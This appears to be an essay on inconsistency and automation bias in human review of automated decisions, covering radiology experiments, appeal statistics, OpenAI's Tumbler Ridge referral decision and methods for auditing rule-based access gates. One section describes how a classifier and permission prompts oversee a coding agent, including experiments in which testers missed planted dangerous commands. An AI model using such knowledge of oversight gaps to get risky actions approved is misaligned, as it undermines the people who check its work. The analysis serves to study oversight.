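Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that should be identical. Their book *Noise* (2021) describes audits in which several professionals judge the same case. These audits don't require knowing the correct answer. Collins explains in a blog post that noise is calculated by dividing the difference between two judgments by their average, then averaging the result over all pairs. Quotes of $200 and $400 differ by $200 and average $300, so the noise is 67%.

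*How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports that at one insurance company the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters settling the same claim. A 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter quotes $7,250 and another $12,750. In the article's survey of 828 senior executives, the median expected variation in expert judgments was 10%, which would mean quotes of $9,500 and $10,500.

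Criminal sentencing varies on a similar scale. In a study of judges summarised by Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Moderators choose from a short list of actions instead of naming a price, so these percentages don't apply to them. The executives' mistake may well apply, because managers who see only one decision per case can't see that another moderator would have decided differently. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a financial firm that discovered such inconsistency by accident, when a customer submitted the same file to two of its offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

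### When the reviewer can see the score

Reviewers often see an automated assessment along with the case. Microsoft's employees, for instance, confirm or correct findings from an earlier automated review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Anchoring is a related tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees.

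Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
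| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures to hospitals, because the researchers made up the AI system's suggestions.

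A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial AI product. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined mammograms first unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's markings and scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that for cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also looked at these images slightly less closely.

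The readers did not accept every marking. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy patient, they correctly cleared the patient more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). In one such case, the AI marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall this patient when working alone, but only two did after seeing the scores. The low scores may have reassured them. A "severity: low" label next to a conversation could reassure a moderator in the same way, even if the classifier is wrong.

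One proposed remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this by Pesapane and colleagues. When radiologists saw a wrong AI recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it only after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The order therefore made little difference, although recording the first answer lets an auditor see that the reviewer changed her mind. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations cut both rates by roughly half.

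The design of a review form can also affect the outcome. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false objections. Similarly, a form that requires a written reason for overturning a flag, but not for confirming it, could push moderators towards confirming flags.

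Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so the outcome of a case might depend on who reviews it. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. The type of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Applying a usage policy to an ambiguous conversation seems closer to catching the second type.

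The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores and finds at most very modest effects on their decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. However, the high-quality studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. Judges, unlike most moderators, also have time for each case and must defend their decisions in public.

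### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace these prompts by default with a classifier that blocks risky actions, and published data to support the change.

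According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger.

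Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands (89%), while 143 testers (13.6%) rejected them. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%.

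Human approval would have added very little to the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected only six of these. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but it would have interrupted the user for every action.

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. But 62% of real users have at some point opted out of some reviewing, either by skipping permission checks or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so some of this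 difference may come from the people or their projects.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. This rule is explicit and anyone can read it, but it leaves the decision to the kind of reviewer who did so badly in the experiment. The software should at least ask much less often, and users may pay more attention to prompts when they are rare. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to infrastructure their customers depend on.

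### Bans, appeals and reversals

Appeals are the main public evidence of how often reviewers at AI companies change a decision. Anthropic has released figures every six months, starting with its *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
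| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's bans rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and then increased almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Appeals in the first half of 2026 were more than three times as likely to succeed as those a year earlier. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or a larger share of the people who appealed may have been innocent. To find out, Anthropic would need people to review a random sample of bans again, including those nobody appealed, without knowing the first decision.

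Social media and other online platforms reverse a far larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that they have overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed internally. Many of those decisions concerned single posts or their visibility, while Anthropic's figures concern whole accounts. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them.

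OpenAI's headline figures are less useful for this purpose. *Trust & transparency* gives the number of child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 (126,597) and of government requests, but not of bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes more detailed data for the EU in separate files. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that they list some warnings under the heading for suspensions, so anyone who counted suspensions from these files would overestimate how many people lost access.

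A user who reports harmful content may not learn whether anyone has reviewed it. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used an account registered to a 13-year-old to send OpenAI 20 reports about harmful ChatGPT answers. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, it received one reply within two weeks, which didn't identify the report it was answering. Staff may have read the other 19, but the group had no way to know.

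### Green's objection and the case for reviewers

If reviewers often miss a machine's errors, requiring human review can do more harm than good, because it can make a poor system look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people can't reliably do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, rather than the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

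Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, requiring them to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt it. Policymakers have mostly not followed this advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default answer in US policy on government AI.

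Green's argument is about public agencies, but an AI company that advertises human review also needs evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Anthropic's test of permission prompts provided the kind of evidence Green asks for, and in that case the results were a reason not to rely on people.

People still have abilities that a fixed rule lacks. Green accepts that discretion is valuable in situations a system's designers didn't foresee, and discusses a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken scores. They had information from the calls that the scores didn't fully capture. A moderator who reads a whole conversation can see that a violent passage belongs to a novel, and investigators can recognise a new kind of fraud before anyone has written a rule or collected training examples for it.

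A reviewer can also explain a decision in terms that a customer can dispute. If the reviewer writes "the user asked for a working phishing page", the customer can reply that it was for a training course their employer had commissioned, and a second reviewer can check this. The written reason may not be why the first reviewer made the decision, as Lipton pointed out about college admissions. It is still useful because the company can test whether the reason is true and whether it has applied the same reason to other customers.

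Finally, companies can hold reviewers responsible by retraining them, moving them to other work or dismissing them. This is fair only if the reviewer had a real chance to get the decision right. If a reviewer approves 50 harmless commands and then misses a dangerous one that 95% of people in the same position would also have missed, the responsibility lies with whoever designed the review.

### Guidelines, second opinions and measured agreement

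Written guidelines narrow the range of decisions a reviewer can defend, but people apply even detailed ones differently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three language models, all using the same detailed definitions of harm. The people were unanimous less often than the models in all three categories tested. In some cases, they assigned a conversation to a related category, such as financial harm, without considering whether it also met the definition they were supposed to apply.

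Better training would probably fix some of these mistakes, but definitions change often, and retraining every reviewer each time is expensive. A language model is given the current definitions with every case, which is one reason for companies to use models as reviewers. The review then depends on another learned component, and models that agree may share the same errors.

With a second reviewer, the company can see where the reviewers disagree and must decide how to handle it. In the example of the 100 accounts, five go to the senior team if both reviewers must agree to refer an account, but 15 go if either can refer one. To predict the outcome, a customer would need to know which rule the company uses.

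Majority votes make decisions more predictable mainly when reviewers already mostly agree. Suppose 90% of a company's reviewers would ban a certain customer. One randomly chosen reviewer bans her 90% of the time, and a majority of three independent reviewers does so 97% of the time. If only 60% would ban her, a panel of three raises the chance only to 65%, and a panel of five to 68%. The outcome remains uncertain because the company's staff disagree about what the policy requires, so clarifying the policy would help more than enlarging the panel.

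Panels also take a lot of staff time, so they work best when a company reserves them for disputed cases. *Venire* (2024) presents a system for volunteer moderators of online communities. It uses machine learning to choose which cases go to a panel, and it made decisions more consistent and revealed disagreements that moderators would otherwise have missed. *Guarding with Judgment* used a model as an additional check on its annotators. It sent an adjudicator all 4,032 cases in which the two annotators disagreed, along with 932 in which they agreed but the model's label differed. This check can catch some errors that both annotators make, which can't be found by measuring their agreement.

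*SalamahBench* used two annotators for only a sample of its prompts. After they had agreed well on the sample, single annotators labelled the other 10,254 prompts. A provider could review flagged accounts the same way. If two reviewers reach the same decision on 90% of a random sample, an outsider can expect a second reviewer to confirm about 90% of similar cases. The outsider still can't tell which cases a second reviewer would decide differently, and the estimate becomes outdated when the policy, the staff or the mix of cases changes.

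*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends giving reviewers enough time, requiring them to give reasons when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Companies could also insert cases with known answers into the normal workload, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and publish how many their reviewers got right. OpenAI's report for 2024 describes regular checks of its reviewers' work by internal experts but doesn't include the reviewers' error or agreement rates.

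## OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge account

One escalation path became public in unusual detail because of a mass shooting. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

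### Two questions about one account

Sixteen days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, explaining that human reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer it to law enforcement (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI concluded that the account broke its policies and closed it. It did not refer the account to law enforcement because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

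OpenAI had described the threshold a few days earlier as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Someone can be dangerous without typing out a plan, but OpenAI seems to have treated the lack of a visible plan as a sign that the risk was too low.

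The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed what to do after Van Rootselaar had described, over several days, scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw a possible sign of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The threshold could be read either way, as written guidelines often can in borderline cases.

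### The same phrase after the revision

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since changed how it decides on referrals. It had refined its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria had also become "more flexible", because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

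OpenAI also described its standard in two public posts, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which appeared two months after the ban, and *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The table lists the four descriptions by the date of the event or statement each belongs to.

| Date | Standard | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025, as OpenAI described it in February 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | No referral of this account |
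| August 2025 | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI "may refer" the case |
| February 2026 | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user doesn't discuss target, means and timing | OpenAI would refer this account |
| April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with the same flexibility | OpenAI notifies the police |

"Imminent and credible risk" describes both the standard that the account failed to meet in 2025 and the one it would meet in 2026. Reviewers now accept different evidence of such a risk, so someone who knew only the phrase could not have told which standard OpenAI was using.

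The word "imminent" is especially hard to interpret. It normally refers to something about to happen, and the attack came about eight months after the ban. If the messages from June 2025 would now qualify, reviewers must either be looking further ahead or need less evidence that an attack is close. OpenAI's April post mentions "structured criteria" for assessing the overall level of risk but doesn't list them. Mother Jones (2026) asked the company how it assesses such cases and got no answers to its specific questions. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

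OpenAI seems to have done at least part of its work with outside experts on the revision before the attack, since O'Leary dates that work to "several months ago". She says what OpenAI would do if it found the account today, but doesn't mention whether staff went back to accounts they had banned under the old criteria. Unless someone reopens those cases, the more flexible criteria help only with new ones.

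### What a reader could have predicted

In June 2025, customers could learn little about referrals. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's privacy policy for countries outside the EU and the United States let the company share personal data with authorities to protect the public but left the choice to the company. The August post set out the procedure, so a reader could have predicted the order of the steps, but most of the outcomes depended on things the post didn't contain.

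| Step | What OpenAI has described | What settled this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Automated systems look for signs of violence | Scores and thresholds that OpenAI doesn't publish |
| Review | A small trained team reads flagged conversations | How those people understood the messages |
| Ban | Reviewers may ban users who plan to harm others | A finding that the account broke the usage policy |
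| Referral | OpenAI may report an imminent threat | Staff's view of the risk and management's decision |
| Keeping a banned user out | A system looks for repeat offenders | Whether the system linked her accounts |

The ban was the easiest outcome to predict, because OpenAI prohibits using its services for violence and says it bans people for it. The referral was much harder to predict. Under the August wording, OpenAI "may" refer a case even after its reviewers have found an imminent threat, so a reader who knew their finding still couldn't be sure whether OpenAI would refer the case. Under the April wording, OpenAI notifies the police in such cases, which removes that uncertainty. Nobody outside the company can predict the reviewers' finding from either version.

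The first step contains learned components. OpenAI's April post lists classifiers and reasoning models among its detection tools, alongside blocklists and hash matching. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. She did not give the current values or commit OpenAI to lowering them or publishing the results of the reassessments. A lower threshold would send more accounts to reviewers, but it would not have changed the June 2025 decision, because the system had already flagged that account.

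In BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, Solomon welcomed OpenAI's willingness to change but said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments in its letter. One commitment was transparency about OpenAI's reports to law enforcement. The headline figures on OpenAI's transparency page for the first half of 2026 include 28 emergency requests from governments, but not how many cases the company referred to the police on its own initiative. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much difference the more flexible criteria have made.

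### The second account

Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activities, but it missed her. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

It is unclear when she opened the second account. News reports generally say she created it after the ban. But Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) cites a court filing in which OpenAI's lawyers describe an account that averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. Infobae doesn't specify which account, but the figures can't describe only the first, which OpenAI closed in June. If they describe only the second, it already existed at the time of the ban, and a check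 that looked only for new sign-ups would have missed it.

O'Leary also doesn't mention whether the violence detector ever flagged the second account. If it did, reviewers may have treated her as a new user with no history. Otherwise, either her messages had become less alarming or the detector missed them. Linking a user's accounts more reliably would fix only some of these possible faults. OpenAI promised to strengthen its detection of repeat offenders, and its April post says a ban may now include closing the same user's other accounts.

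The families suing OpenAI also allege that when it bans people for dangerous behaviour, it tells them how to resume using the service and gives tips for getting round a 30-day suspension, according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. No court has tested this claim.

### The dispute over who decided

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, with new allegations about how the company reached its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations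 and policy, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations considerations played any part.

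The Wall Street Journal had already reported that some employees wanted to call the police, and Kwon's statement, as Bond quotes it, doesn't deny this. It is unclear how many did. The plaintiffs now refer to two reviewers, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), the mother of a wounded girl says 12, which may count everyone who took part in the discussion. The main dispute is over who rejected the recommendation and why. Kwon describes a hard judgment by the people whose job it was to make it, while the plaintiffs claim the outcome depended on people and motives that are missing from OpenAI's description of the path.

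By early December 2026, no court had decided between these accounts or ruled on whether OpenAI should have called the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech.

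On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She allowed only narrow redactions, for material such as advice on making explosives or other weapons. Her decision could help outsiders judge the case.

In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute was working with OpenAI to assess its safety protocols. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation mainly concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, so it may not settle whether the referral decision was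 sound.

### The cost of referring more accounts

Before the attack, OpenAI faced criticism for being too willing to report its users. In August 2025, the company disclosed in a post that staff might pass threatening conversations to the police, and Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" that it was scanning their chats. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its caution in February 2026 by saying that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example if officers arrive unannounced.

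The families' lawyers allege a less sympathetic reason, that "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Even if that was OpenAI's reasoning, the number of reports would still matter. OpenAI hasn't published real figures, but suppose that 3,000 accounts a year look as alarming as this one did, and that three of their owners will attack someone. Reporting them all would give the police a chance to stop three attacks, but the other 2,997 reports would be about people who would have hurt nobody. If looser criteria raised the total to 30,000 accounts and included one more attacker, the police would get a chance to stop one more attack, along with 26,999 more reports about people who would have hurt nobody.

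The harm from those reports would depend on what the police do with them. Checking a name against existing records is much less intrusive than sending armed officers to a teenager's home. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have also failed to act properly on reports they received. He still thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

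The best argument for a referral is that the police knew things OpenAI didn't. They had gone to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had at one point taken guns from the house and later returned them. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. OpenAI's reviewers had only what she typed. A message that looks like fiction by itself can look different next to such a history, and threat-assessment teams exist to combine this kind of information.

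The same history makes it harder to know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police already had several warnings, and the guns they had returned were not the ones she used. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That is possible, but nobody can show that a call would have prevented it.

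*Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. Companies would then no longer choose the standard themselves. But if the law used the words "imminent and credible risk", reviewers would still have to decide what they mean in each case. A threshold also wouldn't help with conversations that companies don't read. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's contracts with businesses, which cover more than nine million users, largely prevent it from seeing those users' chats.

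### Judging the decision afterwards

Readers of the June 2025 messages now know what the user went on to do, which may make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If that is correct, a reviewer looking for a named target would not have found the school, and staff could have applied the old criteria faithfully and still missed someone who later killed people. The enforcement claim would then hold, but the adequacy claim would be in serious doubt. Hindsight doesn't explain the whole disagreement, however, because some employees wanted to call the police before anyone had been hurt.

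OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today has the same weakness. O'Leary gave it after the attack, when the company could hardly have said anything else. A better test would be to mix the June 2025 messages with those from other accounts OpenAI flagged at the time, remove names and dates, and have threat assessors who don't know what any of the users went on to do apply the current criteria to all of them. The results would show how often assessors pick out this account and how many harmless people they would also report. The released logs could supply her messages, but only OpenAI has the others.

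## Finding and documenting the learned parts

To find out what a rule-based layer depends on, an auditor has to examine the programs, lists and people that supply its inputs, not just the wording of its rules. In an invented example, a company offers an AI model for security research. Applicants must live in a supported country, pass an identity check, not be on a blocklist, have a risk score below 0.80 and have fewer than three policy violations in the past 90 days. If the score is 0.60 or higher, a reviewer must also approve the applicant's stated purpose.

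### Listing the dependencies

For each condition, the auditor identifies what supplies the answer, then does the same for that source's inputs. She stops at training data, a person's decision, or something a person wrote down. In the table, "fitted" marks learned components and "judged" marks tuned judgments, including reviewers' decisions.

| Condition | Data source | Written, fitted or judged | Who can change it | How often it changes |
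| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in a supported country | Country list and a vendor's location database | List written, locations partly fitted | Legal team, database vendor | List twice a year, database weekly |
| Passes the identity check | A vendor's document, face and liveness scores | Requirement written, scores fitted, cutoffs judged | Product manager, identity vendor | Requirement rarely, the rest without notice |
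| Is not on the blocklist | 40,000 email addresses from staff and a content classifier | Staff entries judged, other entries fitted | Safety team, a nightly program | Daily |
| Has a risk score below 0.80 | A second classifier, trained on past bans | Score fitted, 0.80 judged | Engineers, head of safety | Classifier monthly, 0.80 about once a year |
| Has fewer than three violations in 90 days | Violations that the content classifier flagged and staff confirmed | Both numbers judged, flags fitted, confirmations judged | Policy team, engineers, reviewers | Numbers rarely, records constantly |
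| Has an approved purpose, if the score is 0.60 or higher | Application form and review guidelines | Guidelines written, 0.60 and the approval judged | Policy team, reviewers | Guidelines quarterly, judgment case by case |

Every row contains something fitted or judged, even the one about countries, which relies on the vendor's estimated locations.

The last two columns are likely to be the hardest to fill in, especially for vendors' products. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports advice that Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, gave to banks in November 2026. Vendors can add AI features or switch models under contracts that predate those features, so Polsinelli recommends cataloguing the AI inside third-party products too. It also suggests contract terms that require notice of material changes and give the bank audit rights.

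The auditor should also record links between rows. In this gate, the content classifier adds addresses to the blocklist and flags violations. The violations lead to bans, and the risk classifier is trained on the bans. If the content classifier misclassifies a security researcher's work as an attack, that one mistake can count against her in three gate conditions.

### Five tests

The table shows where a decision could depend on a learned part, but not how often it does. To measure that, the auditor needs past applications with their original inputs. Suppose she has 10,000, of which the gate refused 1,000.

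She can replay them after an update, changing only the risk classifier. As with the retrained fraud model, the total may change much less than the individual decisions. If refusals fall from 1,000 to 980, the gate may have admitted 140 people it refused before and refused 120 it admitted before, a total of 260 changed decisions. She should first run the old version twice, because some decisions may vary without an update. Testing an update to the identity check this way is harder because it requires the original selfies, which the company may have deleted to protect applicants' privacy.

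To see how much the risk score matters, an auditor can give every applicant the same low score, such as 0.50, and compare the decisions. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 refused applicants failed only the score condition, 250 failed only the blocklist and 200 failed both. Giving everyone the low score admits 550 people, and emptying the blocklist instead admits 250. Doing both at once admits all 1,000, so an auditor who tested only one condition at a time would miss the 200 people who failed both.

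Varying the threshold shows how many people are close to it. At 0.80, the score rules out 750 applicants. Suppose a threshold of 0.85 would rule out 710 and one of 0.75 would rule out 1,130. Then 380 applicants score between 0.75 and 0.80, and an update that raised every score by 0.05 would exclude them too. This doesn't show which threshold is best, because the company can't observe what the refused applicants would have done with access. To find out, it could admit a small random sample of them under close supervision, if the possible harm is limited enough.

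The auditor draws 200 random entries from the blocklist and looks for a record of which person or system added each one, and on what evidence. If she finds no record for 20 of them, about 4,000 of the 40,000 entries probably have no known origin, give or take 1,700. She should also sample from the applications that the list blocked, since a single entry may block anywhere from zero to hundreds of people. Neither sample can reveal harmful addresses that are missing from the list.

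In the last test, she gives the same applications to two reviewers, who work separately and don't see the risk score. This measures how much the outcome depends on the reviewer. She can then show the applications to other reviewers with altered scores. If they approve 80% of applications marked 0.62 but only 50% of the same applications marked 0.78, the score is strongly influencing decisions that the company attributes to human judgment.

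### NIST's rules for identity systems

The identity guidelines that NIST (2025) finalised in July 2025 contain some of the most direct requirements for documenting the learned parts of a safeguard. Temoshok and colleagues write that all uses of AI and machine learning "SHALL be documented and communicated to organizations that rely on these systems". Anyone who uses AI or machine learning must also tell the organisations that use their technology how they trained their models, what data they used and how often they update the models, and must give them "the results of all testing completed on their algorithms".

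In the invented gate, these rules would let the company fill in much of the identity row. They would help applicants less, because the vendor owes this information to the company, not to them. The AI section also omits the score thresholds that separate a pass from a fail. Elsewhere, Temoshok and colleagues recommend tracking the failure rate of each step in the identity check, which would at least show where applicants drop out.

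The guidelines also require human staff who can override the software's results when software handles a complaint. This requirement is narrower than a right to have a person overturn the identity check itself. An AI developer that wants to rely on any of these rules would have to write them into its contract with the identity vendor.

### When a bank's rule counts as a model

US bank regulators have had to decide which of a bank's systems are "models" that need validation, meaning checks that they perform as expected. The *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other regulators, covers software that looks for money laundering. Under the statement, a simple tool that flags transactions on a single factor, such as cash above a certain value, was probably not a model. More complex monitoring systems could be, and each bank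 had to decide for its own systems. The regulators considered it prudent to test "the filtering criteria and thresholds" of an automated monitoring system periodically, whether or not the bank called it a model.

The regulators withdrew that statement on 17 April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) now defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" was not in the older definition. The new one excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software", provided that no such theories underpin "their design or use".

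The proviso matters for threshold-based monitoring. A rule that reports every cash deposit above an amount fixed by law is outside the definition. If a bank instead sets the amount at the 99th percentile of its customers' past deposits, it has used statistics to design the rule, so the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the rule may be too simple to count as "complex". When a trained model scores each transaction, that model seems to fall within the definition, however simple the rule that acts on its score.

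In its guidance, the Federal Reserve treats reliance on common data and dependencies among models as risks in their own right, which would cover the links between rows in the invented gate. It also suggests comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes when the model's design relies heavily on expert judgment. The guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face criticism just for ignoring it, although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

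The OCC addressed these newer systems on 4 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the agency's framework lists points for examiners to consider, including whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. It imposes no new requirements on banks.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate whether a person will repay a loan. *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in 2023, began after a lender refused a woman a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to sign contracts.

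The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that, under EU data protection law, producing a score on which a third party "draws strongly" is itself "automated individual decision-making". Otherwise, there might be nobody who had to explain the decision, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and even then it requires safeguards. She can also ask the agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

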